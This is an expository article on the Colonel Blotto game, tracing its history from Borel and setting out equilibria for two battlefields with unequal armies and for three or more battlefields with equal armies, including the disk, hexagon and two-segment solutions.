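# How battlefields and troops shape equilibrium in the Colonel Blotto game

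## The rules of Colonel Blotto and the ideas needed to solve it

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide an army of fixed size among several battlefields without seeing how the other divides theirs. The larger force wins each battlefield, and troops sent to one battlefield do not help on any other. The same problem arises outside war. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for control engineers, gives the examples of rival politicians dividing campaign resources, firms spreading advertisements over regions, and a defender protecting a collection of websites from an attacker.

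The French mathematician Émile Borel published the first version of the game in 1921, seven years before John von Neumann's major paper on games of strategy. *A Tactical Lobbying Game* (Young, 1978) describes Borel's example as a defence problem, in which a player must hold three points against an aggressor with equal forces. Borel considered both troops that players can divide into any fraction and troops that come in whole units. His whole-unit example had seven troops a side and three battlefields, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024).

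The game was later named after Colonel Blotto, who appears in a 1933 puzzle book by Hubert Phillips, writing as "Caliban". In the puzzle, Blotto has four units to send against four fortresses, which three hostile units occupy in some unknown arrangement. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, found him there and in a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote as if readers already knew the colonel. The name is often credited instead to Gross and Wagner (1950), for *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a RAND Corporation memorandum in which "Colonel Blotto and the enemy" fight over a set of hills.

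### Ties and the two ways of keeping score

Blotto(T, n) is the game in which each player has T indivisible troops and there are n battlefields. When the armies can differ in size, the budget ratio b is the size of the smaller army divided by the size of the larger one, so b = 1 means equal armies. In the simplest version, all battlefields are worth the same.

Equal forces on a battlefield produce a tie, which different papers score in different units. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give each player half the battlefield's value. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, then averages over the battlefields. These rules are equivalent because a player who takes a share s of n battlefields, counting each tie as half, wins n(2s − 1) more battlefields than they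 lose. One player's gain is the other's loss under both rules, so the game is constant-sum in the first set of units and zero-sum in the second.

Some tie rules change the game. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski analyse a version in which each player has 120 troops for six battlefields and both lose a tied battlefield. If each sends 20 troops everywhere, both get nothing, whereas the half-and-half rule would give each player three battlefields. Both therefore have a strong reason to try a different allocation. The total payoff depends on how often the players tie, so the game is no longer zero-sum. With divisible troops, the tie rule often makes no difference, although some cases need a modified rule for an equilibrium to exist.

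The game also has two common objectives. In the first, each player tries to win as many battlefields as possible, so winning four out of five is better than winning three. In the second, called the majority payoff, whoever wins more battlefields wins the game, and the margin doesn't matter.

In Borel's setting, battlefields won minus battlefields lost gives the same payoff as the majority rule. Suppose both players have equal armies, deploy all their troops and meet on three battlefields. A player who wins any battlefield must lose another, because otherwise that player would have the larger army. The only possible results are therefore a 2–1 win, one battlefield each with a tie on the third, or ties on all three. The difference is +1 or −1 in the first case and 0 in the other two, which matches the majority payoff.

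Both conditions are needed. The division (2,2,2) beats (1,1,1) by 3–0, whether the loser had only three troops or had six and held three back. (Holding troops back is never useful when players count battlefields, since adding the spare troops somewhere cannot lower the score.)

With four battlefields, the majority payoff and the battlefield count start to differ, but only because of ties. A player can win 3–1, or 2–1 with one battlefield tied. Both are majority wins, but the counts are +2 and +1. With five battlefields, the payoffs can differ even without ties. In Blotto(10,5), the division (2,2,2,2,2) beats (10,0,0,0,0) by 4–1 and loses to (3,3,3,1,0) by 3–2. A player who uses it against those two opponents equally often is one battlefield ahead on average but wins only half the games. Majority games of this size are also much harder to solve, and from here on the payoff is the battlefield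 count unless otherwise stated.

### Why one division is rarely safe

A pure strategy is one definite division of the army. With six troops and three battlefields, consider (3,2,1), (1,3,2) and (2,1,3):

- (1,3,2) beats (3,2,1), losing the first battlefield and winning the other two.
- (2,1,3) beats (1,3,2), losing only the second battlefield.
- (3,2,1) beats (2,1,3), losing only the third.

Troop allocations can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such games are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

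Any division on three or more battlefields that puts at least two troops on one of them has the same problem. An opponent with an equal army can copy it, then move two troops off that battlefield and add one to each of two others. The opponent then loses one battlefield, wins two and ties the rest. Even the equal split (2,2,2) loses this way, to (3,3,0).

A division can be safe only if no battlefield holds more than one troop, which is impossible when there are more troops than battlefields. In Blotto(3,3), the division (1,1,1) is safe because an opponent needs at least two troops to win a battlefield, and must then leave another one empty and so lose it.

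The number of divisions also grows quickly. Each division can be represented as a row of T troops, with n − 1 dividers separating the battlefields. The row has T + n − 1 places, and choosing which of them hold dividers fixes the division. There are therefore C(T + n − 1, n − 1) pure strategies, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Game | Pure strategies |
|---|---:|
| Blotto(5,3) | 21 |
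| Blotto(6,3) | 28 |
| Blotto(10,3) | 66 |
| Blotto(10,5) | 1,001 |
| Blotto(120,6) | 234,531,275 |

Doubling the troops from five to ten on three battlefields roughly triples the number of ways to divide them. Keeping ten troops and adding two battlefields multiplies that number by about fifteen. If troops can be split into fractions, there are infinitely many ways to divide them.

### Mixed strategies, equilibrium, value and exploitability

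An opponent who knows how a player has divided their troops can usually beat that division, so the player needs to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies to which it assigns positive probability. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) credits Borel's 1921 paper with introducing both the game and mixed strategies.

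A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the stronger player at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, and the weaker player can hold them to exactly that amount. This payoff is the value of the game. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same value. Dziubiński notes that they are also interchangeable, so one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another still form an equilibrium. Neither player therefore has to guess which equilibrium the opponent is using. When the armies are equal, the game is symmetric, so its value is half the battlefields, or zero if the score is battlefields won minus lost.

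Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is how much more a best-responding opponent can get against the strategy than the value of the game would give them. With equal armies and a value of zero, it is the best score any opponent can achieve against the strategy. Bichler and Ghosh use the closely related term regret for the most a player could gain by switching strategy while the other player keeps theirs. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when both players' regrets are zero.

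Suppose a player randomises around the six-troop cycle, choosing (3,2,1), (1,3,2) and (2,1,3) with probability one third each. This mixture breaks even against each of the three divisions, but it does not solve the game, because the opponent has 25 other divisions to choose from. For example, (3,3,0) draws with (3,2,1) and (1,3,2) and beats (2,1,3) by 2–1. Its average score is one third of a battlefield, and no other division does better, so the exploitability of the mixture is 1/3.

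If troops are indivisible, the game is finite and therefore has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Existence is harder to prove for divisible troops because the payoff jumps at ties, where an arbitrarily small extra force turns a tie into a win. Perchet and colleagues relied on general theorems about discontinuous games for the existence of equilibria. Bichler and Ghosh point out that the conditions of those theorems can fail in Blotto, and they prove directly that the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold them.

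### Marginals, couplings and General Lotto

Searching by hand for an equilibrium among 1,001 divisions, let alone 234 million, would be hopeless. Blotto is tractable because the score is a sum over battlefields. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a player can work out the expected score on each battlefield separately and add the results.

For this the player needs only the opponent's marginal distribution on each battlefield, that is, how likely each size of force is there, ignoring the other battlefields. If the opponent's force on a battlefield is the random number X, then sending y troops there earns on average

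P(X < y) − P(X > y),

the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. It makes no difference which forces the opponent tends to send together. (With majority payoffs this generally fails, because a battlefield may be decisive or worthless depending on what happens on the others.)

This explains why the cycle failed. In that mixture, each battlefield receives 1, 2 or 3 troops with equal probability. The table compares the expected score against those marginals with the expected score against an opponent who sends 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops to each battlefield with equal probability.

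| Troops sent | Against 1–3, equally likely | Against 0–4, equally likely |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1 | −4/5 |
| 1 | −2/3 | −2/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2/3 | +2/5 |
| 4 | +1 | +4/5 |
| 5 or 6 | +1 | +1 |

In the middle column, the first troop on a battlefield adds only 1/3, while the second and third add 2/3 each. A division can therefore score more by abandoning one battlefield and using its troops where they add more, as (3,3,0) does. In the right-hand column, each of the first four troops adds 2/5 and further troops add less, so moving troops between battlefields gains nothing. A division scores zero if it sends at most four troops to each battlefield, and below zero otherwise. A mixed strategy with these marginals therefore has an exploitability of zero.

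Whether such a strategy exists is a separate question, because the three forces have to add up to six every time. Drawing them independently will not do. Of the 125 equally likely combinations of three numbers from 0 to 4, only 19 add up to six, and 53 exceed it. The player has to correlate the draws. One way is to choose among these five divisions with equal probability:

(0,2,4), (1,4,1), (2,1,3), (3,3,0), (4,0,2).

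Each of the five divisions uses six troops, and across the five, each battlefield receives every number of troops from 0 to 4 exactly once. Together, the divisions form an equilibrium strategy for Blotto(6,3).

A joint distribution that combines given marginals in this way is called a coupling, and in Blotto every draw from it must also meet the budget. Usually more than one coupling is possible. For example, swapping the second and third battlefields in all five divisions replaces (0,2,4) with (0,4,2) and so on. This gives a different strategy with the same marginals, and therefore the same expected score against any opponent. This is one reason Blotto games can have so many equilibria.

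Much of the later theory splits the problem this way. Roberson's doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, separates finding the equilibrium marginals from joining them into a full strategy. Perchet and colleagues describe a Blotto strategy in the same two parts and use results from probability theory on when random variables can add up to a constant.

The first part becomes much easier without the requirement of a coupling. In the General Lotto game, the number of troops a player sends must match the player's total only on average. A player with six troops may sometimes send eight if they send fewer than six at other times. The three independent draws from 0 to 4, which were illegal in Blotto, are legal here because they average two troops each and six in total. With equal battlefields, the game reduces to a single comparison in which each player chooses a distribution of non-negative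 numbers with a given average, and the player with the higher draw wins. Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (2008) introduced the name and solved the whole-number version. The economist Roger Myerson had defined a version with divisible troops in 1993 without using that name.

A General Lotto equilibrium is also a Blotto equilibrium if each player can couple their marginals into a joint distribution that always stays within their budget. Every strategy allowed in Blotto is also allowed in General Lotto, so if no deviation is profitable in General Lotto, none is profitable in Blotto.

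But some marginals have no coupling, even when their averages add up to the budget. Suppose a player with six troops wants to send either nothing or four troops to each of three battlefields, with equal probability. The average total is six, as General Lotto requires, but the actual total is always 0, 4, 8 or 12. Leaving some troops unspent does not help, because a total that never exceeds the budget and equals it on average must equal it every time, as Bichler and Ghosh observe. If one army is weak enough or one battlefield valuable enough, the equilibrium marginals of General Lotto have no coupling. The players of Blotto then need different marginals, so solving General Lotto does not solve Blotto.

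## Two battlefields

With two battlefields, a player who chooses a force for the first sends the rest of the army to the second. A single number therefore determines the division, and any distribution over that number respects the budget. This makes it possible to solve the game for unequal armies without General Lotto, which would be of little help because, by the condition Bichler and Ghosh give, players can couple its equilibrium marginals on two equal battlefields only when the armies are equal.

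Suppose troops are divisible and the battlefields are worth the same. The stronger player has an army of size 1 and the weaker player has one of size b, where b is less than 1.

### Hide-and-seek on a line

Let the stronger player send x to the first battlefield and 1 − x to the second, while the weaker player sends y and b − y. The stronger player wins the first battlefield if y < x. They win the second if b − y < 1 − x, which is the same as y > x − (1 − b). They therefore win both exactly when

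x − (1 − b) < y < x.

If y is outside this range, each player wins one battlefield. The weaker player can't win both, because that would take the larger army. If y is at either end of the range, the players tie on one battlefield and the stronger player wins the other. The stronger player's share is therefore 1 inside the range, 3/4 at its ends and 1/2 outside it. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017) gives the same shares.

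This is a game of hide-and-seek. The weaker player hides at a point y between 0 and b, and the stronger player searches an interval of length 1 − b. If the stronger player finds the weaker player, they win one extra battlefield, which is half of the total. If y is at an endpoint of the interval, it counts as half a find. The stronger player's expected share is thus 1/2 plus half the probability of a find.

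Let k be the whole part of 1/(1 − b), the number of intervals of length 1 − b that fit into a line of length 1.

The weaker player can hide at k points spaced 1 − b apart, starting at 0, and choose among them with equal probability. The last point is at (k − 1)(1 − b), which is at most b because k(1 − b) is at most 1. An interval of length 1 − b can contain only one of these points, or have one at each end, each of which counts as half a find. The probability of a find is therefore at most 1/k, whatever the stronger player does.

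The stronger player can guarantee the same probability by laying k search intervals end to end and choosing among them with equal probability. Their total length, k(1 − b), is greater than b, so the first interval can start just below 0 and the last can end just above b. Every hiding place is then inside one interval or at the join between two. The value of the game, as the stronger player's share, is therefore

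1/2 + 1/(2k).

Gross and Wagner reached the same answer in 1950. They found k by dividing the larger army by the difference between the two armies and rounding down. Their value for two equal battlefields is 2/k, measured as battlefields won minus battlefields lost, which converts to the share above. Their weaker player spreads the k points evenly from 0 to b. The points are at least 1 − b apart, so this strategy works just as well.

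### Armies of 1 and 0.6

When b = 0.6, the search interval has length 0.4. Since 1/0.4 = 2.5, k is 2, and each player needs only two ways to divide its troops. The weaker player can send everything to one battlefield or the other, and the stronger player can send 0.3 to one and 0.7 to the other. The table gives the stronger player's share.

| Stronger player's division | Against (0, 0.6) | Against (0.6, 0) |
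|---|---:|---:|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1/2 | 1 |

If both players toss a fair coin to choose their division, the stronger player's expected share is 3/4.

No other division helps the weaker player. The stronger player wins both battlefields with (0.3, 0.7) whenever y is below 0.3, and with (0.7, 0.3) whenever y is above 0.3. If the weaker player chooses (0.3, 0.3), the stronger player wins one battlefield and ties the other with either division, and so still gets 3/4.

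The stronger player cannot improve either. Beating (0, 0.6) on both battlefields requires an x between 0 and 0.4, and beating (0.6, 0) on both requires an x between 0.6 and 1. The even split (0.5, 0.5) loses one battlefield to either of these allocations, so it earns only 1/2.

### The value moves in steps

The value depends on b only through the whole number k, so it stays constant over a range of army sizes and then jumps.

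| Budget ratio b | k | Stronger player's share | Battlefields won minus lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From 1/2 to just below 2/3 | 2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| From 2/3 to just below 3/4 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| From 3/4 to just below 4/5 | 4 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| From 4/5 to just below 5/6 | 5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| From 9/10 to just below 10/11 | 10 | 11/20 | 1/5 |
| 1 | no limit | 1/2 | 0 |

Each step adds one division to the mixture. At b = 0.7, for example, the weaker player can send 0, 0.35 or 0.7 to the first battlefield, and the stronger player can send 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With unequal armies, the players never need more than k divisions each, although infinitely many are available. (Bichler and Ghosh found a two-battlefield game in which, if both players are restricted to an evenly spaced grid, an equilibrium can leave one player able to gain 1/12 of the total value by leaving the grid,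 even when the grid is arbitrarily fine.) With equal armies, each player wins one battlefield or both tie, so every division is as good as any other.

Extra troops are often worthless. A weaker player whose army grows from 0.5 to 0.66 of the stronger player's gains nothing, because there are still at most two allocations for which no single opposing allocation wins both battlefields against each. For the same reason, the stronger player sometimes has troops to spare. At b = 0.6, they could play (0.3, 0.65) and (0.65, 0.3) with equal probability, leaving 5% of their army unused, and still guarantee an expected payoff of 3/4.

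The steps come from the fixed budget. In General Lotto the stronger player's share is 1 − b/2, which falls smoothly as the weaker army grows. The Blotto share equals this at b = 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and the other points where a new step begins, and is higher everywhere between them. At b = 0.6, the share is 0.70 in General Lotto and 0.75 in Blotto. On two battlefields, a budget that must hold on every draw therefore tends to hurt the weaker player.

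The positions of the steps depend on how widely the weaker player can vary its division of troops. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu studied a variant in which neither player may send more to the first battlefield than to the second, so the weaker player can send at most b/2 to the first. At b = 0.6, the stronger player wins both battlefields against every permitted reply by dividing its troops (1/3, 2/3). The stronger player's share takes the same values as in the ordinary game, 1, 3/4, 2/3 and so on, but the first drop comes at b = 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the next at 4/5 instead of 2/3.

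### What the tie rule changes

The tie rule affects the value only where one step ends and another begins. Suppose the weaker army is half the size of the stronger one (b = 1/2). If the stronger player divides their troops (1/2, 1/2) and the weaker player puts everything on one battlefield, the stronger player wins one battlefield and ties the other, which gives them 3/4 when the players split ties. If the stronger player won all ties, they would win both battlefields with the same division, and the value would be 1. Similarly, the value at b = 2/3 would be 3/4 instead of 2/3.

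If the weaker player won all ties, the values in the table would stay the same, but some of the strategies would fail. At b = 0.6, the weaker player could play (0.3, 0.3) against (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) and win one battlefield every time. The stronger player would have to make the search intervals overlap, for example by playing (0.35, 0.65) and (0.65, 0.35).

The majority payoff also moves the boundaries. A win and a tie are enough to win a majority game, so a hit at the end of the search interval counts as a full win. The blog post *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* scores the game by who wins the war overall, so it treats b = 1/2 as a certain win for the stronger side.

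### One battlefield worth more than the other

Gross and Wagner also solved the game for two battlefields of different value. The players can keep the same divisions as before and change only how often they use them. If the less valuable battlefield is worth a fraction c of the other, the stronger player's expected winnings minus losses, in units of the more valuable battlefield, are

(1 + cᵏ) / (1 + c + … + cᵏ⁻¹).

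With c = 1 this is 2/k again.

If b = 0.6, the first battlefield is worth 2 and the second is worth 1, the stronger player chooses (0.7, 0.3) two thirds of the time and (0.3, 0.7) one third of the time. The weaker player sends their whole army to the less valuable battlefield two thirds of the time, because the stronger player usually guards the other one more heavily. On average, the stronger player wins battlefields worth 5/3 more than those they lose. This gives them 7/9 of the total value of 3, slightly more than the 3/4 they would get with equal battlefields.

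### All the equilibria

Two divisions per player are enough at b = 0.6, but many other pairs also work. *Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) described all the equilibria of the two-battlefield game. *Strategic Political Resource Allocation* (Mastronardi, 2009) studied optimal Blotto strategies as a possible model of how parties divide campaign money among congressional districts.

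*Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* explains a graphical method. The graph shows a player's force on the first battlefield on the horizontal axis and their force on the second on the vertical axis. The divisions that use a player's whole army form a diagonal line, and the weaker player's line is below the stronger player's.

A zigzag line starts at the point (b, 0), where the weaker player sends everything to the first battlefield. It goes straight up to the stronger player's diagonal, left to the weaker player's, then up again, and continues this way until it leaves the graph. A second zigzag is its mirror image, starting from (0, b) and going right. The two zigzags mark out k triangles under the weaker player's diagonal and 2k − 1 under the stronger player's. The weaker player uses all k of theirs. The stronger player uses the k triangles that do not overlap the weaker player's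 range of forces on either battlefield.

For b = 0.6, with equal battlefields, the triangles give these ranges for the force on the first battlefield:

| Player | Half of the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Stronger | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The stronger player's unused triangle runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains the even split. The regions are triangles rather than segments of the diagonals because a player may be able to hold some troops back, as in the allocation (0.3, 0.65).

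Choosing from the right triangles is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the stronger player sends 0.25 or 0.75 to the first battlefield with equal probability. Both numbers are in the permitted ranges, but the search intervals leave a gap between 0.25 and 0.35, and a weaker player who chooses a number in that gap always wins a battlefield. If the stronger player uses one full-army division from each range, the two values of x must be at most 0.4 apart. The weaker player's two values of y must be at least 0.4 apart, or a single search interval could cover both. If the weaker player chooses between 0.15 and 0.45, the stronger player can win both battlefields every time by splitting their army evenly.

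The weaker player loses this freedom where a new step begins. At b = 2/3 they must choose 0, 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, because that is the only way to fit three points at least 1/3 apart.

### When the troops are whole units

Liang and co-authors (2023) solved the version with indivisible troops. According to Dziubiński, they found the value for every pair of army sizes. They wrote out all the equilibrium strategies in some cases, and in others they described one player's strategies by a set of conditions.

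Requiring whole troops usually leaves the value unchanged. The weaker player can always use whole-number divisions, since the spacing between them is the difference between the armies. The stronger player's divisions may not be whole numbers. With ten troops against six, they can play (3,7) and (7,3), the whole-number version of the strategy for b = 0.6, and their share is still 3/4. Five troops against three is the same ratio, but the matching divisions would be (1.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 1.5).

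With five whole troops, the stronger player does best by sending 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the first battlefield with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weaker player sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 with the same probabilities. The stronger player's share is 17/24, or about 0.708, halfway between the steps at 3/4 and 2/3.

Splitting troops would help the stronger player more than the weaker one here. If the stronger player alone could do it, their share would rise by 1/24, back to 3/4. If the weaker player alone could do it, they would send 0, 1.5 or 3 troops to the first battlefield with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the stronger player's share would fall by only 1/120, to 7/10.

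In general, the problem arises when dividing the larger army by the difference between the armies leaves a remainder one less than that difference. If the difference is at least two, the share falls halfway to the next step, as it does for five troops against three. The rule is different when the armies differ by one troop, because the stronger player can never win both battlefields and can at best win one and tie the other. The stronger player's share is then the same as with divisible troops if that player has an even number of troops, and lower if the number is odd. With three troops against two, for example, it is 5/8 instead of 2/3.

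## Three battlefields and equal armies

With two equal battlefields and equal armies, every allocation of troops is as good as any other. If troops are divisible, adding a third battlefield makes every allocation beatable, because the opponent can copy it and shift a little force from one battlefield to the other two.

Two numbers now describe how an army is divided, since the third force is whatever remains. The possible divisions therefore fill a triangle instead of a line. If each army has size 1, the triangle's corners are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and its centre is the even split.

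A finite list of divisions is no longer enough when troops can be split. The five-division strategy for Blotto(6,3) is unbeatable with whole units, but an opponent who could split troops would send (4/3, 7/3, 7/3). This beats three of the five divisions by 2–1 and loses to the other two by the same score, for an average gain of 1/5. It works because each of its forces is slightly larger than a whole number that the five-division strategy often uses.

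The weakness shrinks as the units become smaller. If each army has 60 whole troops and a player is equally likely to send any number from 0 to 40 to each battlefield, an opponent who can split troops gains at most 1/41. In the limit, the force on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between zero and two thirds of the army.

### Why uniform marginals cannot be beaten

Suppose a player's force on each battlefield is uniform on [0, 2/3]. An opponent who sends x to a battlefield wins it with probability 3x/2 if x is at most 2/3, and with certainty if x is larger. The probability is therefore never more than 3x/2, and ties have probability zero. Over three battlefields, the opponent's expected number of wins is at most

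3x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 3x₃/2 = (3/2)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 3/2.

This is half the battlefields, which is the value of the game when the armies are equal, so two players who both use such a strategy are in equilibrium. *Distributive politics* (Laslier and Picard, 2000) gives this proof for any number of battlefields.

The opponent does equally well with any division that uses the whole army and sends at most 2/3 to each battlefield. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) wins 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 1.5 battlefields on average. Anything above 2/3 on one battlefield is wasted, so (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) wins only 1.3 and (1, 0, 0) wins only 1.

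The player still needs to couple the three forces so that they always add up to 1. Drawing two of them independently and sending the rest of the army to the third battlefield does not work, because the rest could be anything from −1/3 to 1.

### The disk solution

Borel gave two solutions in a course at the University of Paris in 1936–37, which Jean Ville edited for publication in 1938. The better known is the disk solution, which turns the problem into one of geometry:

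1. Draw an equilateral triangle of height 1, with one side for each battlefield. The distances from any point inside it to the three sides add up to 1, so each point represents a division of the army. (Lines from the point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller triangles with equal bases, whose areas add up to the area of the whole.)
2. Draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Its centre is 1/3 from each side, so its radius is 1/3.
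3. Place a sphere with the same centre and radius around the circle, and choose a point at random on its surface, so that equal areas are equally likely.
4. Move the point straight up or down to the plane of the triangle. It lands inside the circle.
5. Measure its distance from each side, and send that much force to the corresponding battlefield.

We can see why each force is uniform by imagining a vertical wall on one side of the triangle, just touching the sphere. Moving the point vertically does not change its distance from the wall, so the force on that battlefield equals the distance from the wall to the original point on the sphere.

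The points on the sphere within a distance h of the wall form a cap of height h. Archimedes showed that the area of a cap is proportional to its height. The sphere has diameter 2/3, so the probability that the force is less than h is h/(2/3) = 3h/2. This is the uniform distribution on [0, 2/3], and the same argument works for the other two sides.

The player has to choose the point from the sphere. If the player instead chose it uniformly from the flat disk, the forces would cluster around 1/3, because the disk is widest in the middle. The division (1/2, 1/2, 0) would then win about 0.22 more battlefields than it lost, on average. Projecting from the sphere puts more of the points near the edge of the disk. Only 13% land within half the disk's radius of its center, compared with 25% when the point is chosen uniformly from the disk.

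To sample a division, the player can choose a height uniformly between the bottom and top of the sphere, then a compass direction uniformly. This gives equal areas of the sphere equal probability, by Archimedes' result. Suppose the height is 0.6 of the radius above the plane and the direction is straight away from the third side. The point then lands 0.8 of the radius from the centre, by Pythagoras' theorem, a distance of about 0.267. It is 0.267 farther from the third side than the centre is, and half that, 0.133, closer to each of the others. The division is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), or 20, 20 and 60 troops from an army of 100.

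The table shows this draw and three others.

| Height, as a share of the radius | Direction from the centre | Division |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 0.6 | Away from the third side | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| 0 | Towards the first side | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| 0 | Away from the first side | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

The last two points are on the edge of the circle. The disk contains exactly those divisions whose squared forces add up to at most 1/2, so the disk solution never uses (0, 1/3, 2/3), even though each of those forces is within the permitted range.

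### Other couplings

Borel's second solution uses every division that sends at most 2/3 to each battlefield. These divisions form a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with corners at (2/3, 1/3, 0) and its five rearrangements. The probability density is zero at the centre and rises linearly to a constant level along the edge. To sample from it, a player can choose a point uniformly along the edge and multiply its distance from the centre by s, keeping its direction the same, where s is the cube root of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

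Gross and Wagner included both solutions in their 1950 memorandum but left the reader to check that the hexagon gives uniform marginals. Let v be the amount by which the force on the first battlefield exceeds 1/3, in units of 1/3, so that v runs from −1 to 1. On one side of the hexagon v is 1, and on the opposite side it is −1. Along the other four sides together, v is uniform between −1 and 1. After the point moves towards the centre, the first two sides contribute v²/2 to the density at v, and the other four contribute (1 − v²)/2. The total is 1/2 for every v, so the force on the first battlefield is uniform.

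Gross and Wagner then replaced the hexagon with six smaller ones, each a third as wide, one in each corner of the original. A player rolls a die to choose a small hexagon and samples from it as before. On any battlefield, two of the six hexagons cover the lowest third of the range of forces, two the middle third and two the highest, so the marginals are still uniform. Together, the six hexagons have two thirds of the original area. A player can divide each of them in the same way, as many times as they like. After ten rounds, the strategy uses less than 2% of the original area.

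An equilibrium strategy does not need to cover any area at all. Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, constructed one whose support is one-dimensional. Bichler and Ghosh give a general method for coupling three forces by choosing points on line segments, and for this game it needs only two segments. The player draws a force t uniformly from [0, 2/3] for the first battlefield, then tosses a coin to choose between

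(t, 1/3 − t/2, 2/3 − t/2) and (t, 2/3 − t/2, 1/3 − t/2).

The second and third forces differ by 1/3, and the coin flip determines which is larger. The smaller one is uniform on [0, 1/3] and the larger on [1/3, 2/3], so each battlefield receives a force that is uniform on [0, 2/3]. If t = 0.2, for example, the player sends either (0.2, 0.233, 0.567) or (0.2, 0.567, 0.233).

Players can also mix these strategies in any proportions, since mixing couplings with the same marginals preserves those marginals. In *On a game of Borel*, Sobolev (1970) gave another class of solutions to the three-battlefield game.

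### What all the equilibria have in common

Gross and Wagner believed that every solution had uniform marginals but could not prove it. Borel's argument covered only strategies with a sufficiently regular joint distribution, so it excluded strategies concentrated on lines. In 2000, Laslier and Picard still described the general question as open.

Roberson (2006) proved that, with equal armies and at least three equal battlefields, a strategy is an equilibrium strategy if and only if it stays within the budget and has the uniform marginals. The equilibrium marginals are therefore unique, but they can be coupled in more than one way. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) restate the theorem, which also covers some unequal armies, in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*.

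For three battlefields, the hexagon solution gives a short proof that the marginals must be uniform. No division can score above zero on average against an equilibrium strategy. The hexagon solution is also an equilibrium strategy, so it must average exactly zero against any other. Because it uses all the divisions with forces of at most 2/3, essentially all of them must score exactly zero. Moving force between battlefields therefore doesn't change the score inside the hexagon. This requires each additional unit of force to add the same amount to the chance of winning a battlefield against the equilibrium strategy. That chance therefore rises linearly with force between 0 and 2/3, which makes the marginals uniform.

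The equilibrium strategy also cannot send more than 2/3 to any battlefield with positive probability, because it would then lose on average to the disk solution. The distribution could then differ from uniform only by putting positive probability on exactly 0 or exactly 2/3. If a player often sent exactly 2/3, an opponent could gain by sending slightly more. If a player often sent exactly 0, an opponent could win more than half the battlefields on average by splitting evenly.

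Bichler and Ghosh point out that an algorithm with only rational outputs cannot sample from an exact equilibrium of this game, because it cannot produce a continuous uniform distribution. It can still approximate one as closely as desired.

The choice of coupling also doesn't affect how often a player wins the majority game, because the two payoffs are the same with three battlefields and equal armies. Any division that uses the whole army and sends at most 2/3 of it to each battlefield wins exactly half the time against every equilibrium strategy, whether that strategy comes from the disk, the hexagon or the two segments.

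The coupling would matter if the opponent could see part of the division before choosing their own. An opponent who learned the first force in the two-segment strategy would have only two possibilities left for the other forces, whereas the hexagon would leave a continuous range. Weinstein also suggests preferring equilibria that hold up better when one army becomes slightly larger.

### More than three equal battlefields

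With n equal battlefields and equal armies of size 1, the equilibrium marginals are uniform on [0, 2/n]. A force of size x wins a battlefield with probability at most nx/2, so an army wins at most n/2 battlefields on average. The largest force a player sends to one battlefield is always twice the average, so it shrinks as n grows.

Gross and Wagner extended the disk solution by replacing the triangle with a regular polygon of n sides. If the inscribed circle has radius 1/n, the distances from any point inside the polygon to its sides add up to 1, and the sphere construction again makes each distance uniformly distributed. With four battlefields the polygon is a square, so the forces assigned to opposite sides always add up to half the army.

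For n > 3, this construction depends on the order in which the player assigns battlefields to the sides of the polygon. Neighbouring sides tend to receive similar forces, because a point close to one is usually close to the next. Laslier and Picard count (n − 1)!/2 disk solutions, one for each way of arranging the battlefields around the polygon. There are three solutions with four battlefields and 181,440 with ten.

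The player can also construct a strategy without geometry. If n is even, they can pair the battlefields and send one battlefield in each pair an amount x, drawn uniformly from [0, 2/n], and the other 2/n − x. If n is odd, they can use a scaled-down version of the two-segment strategy on three battlefields and pair the rest. With five battlefields, the group of three always receives 3/5 of the army and the pair receives 2/5.

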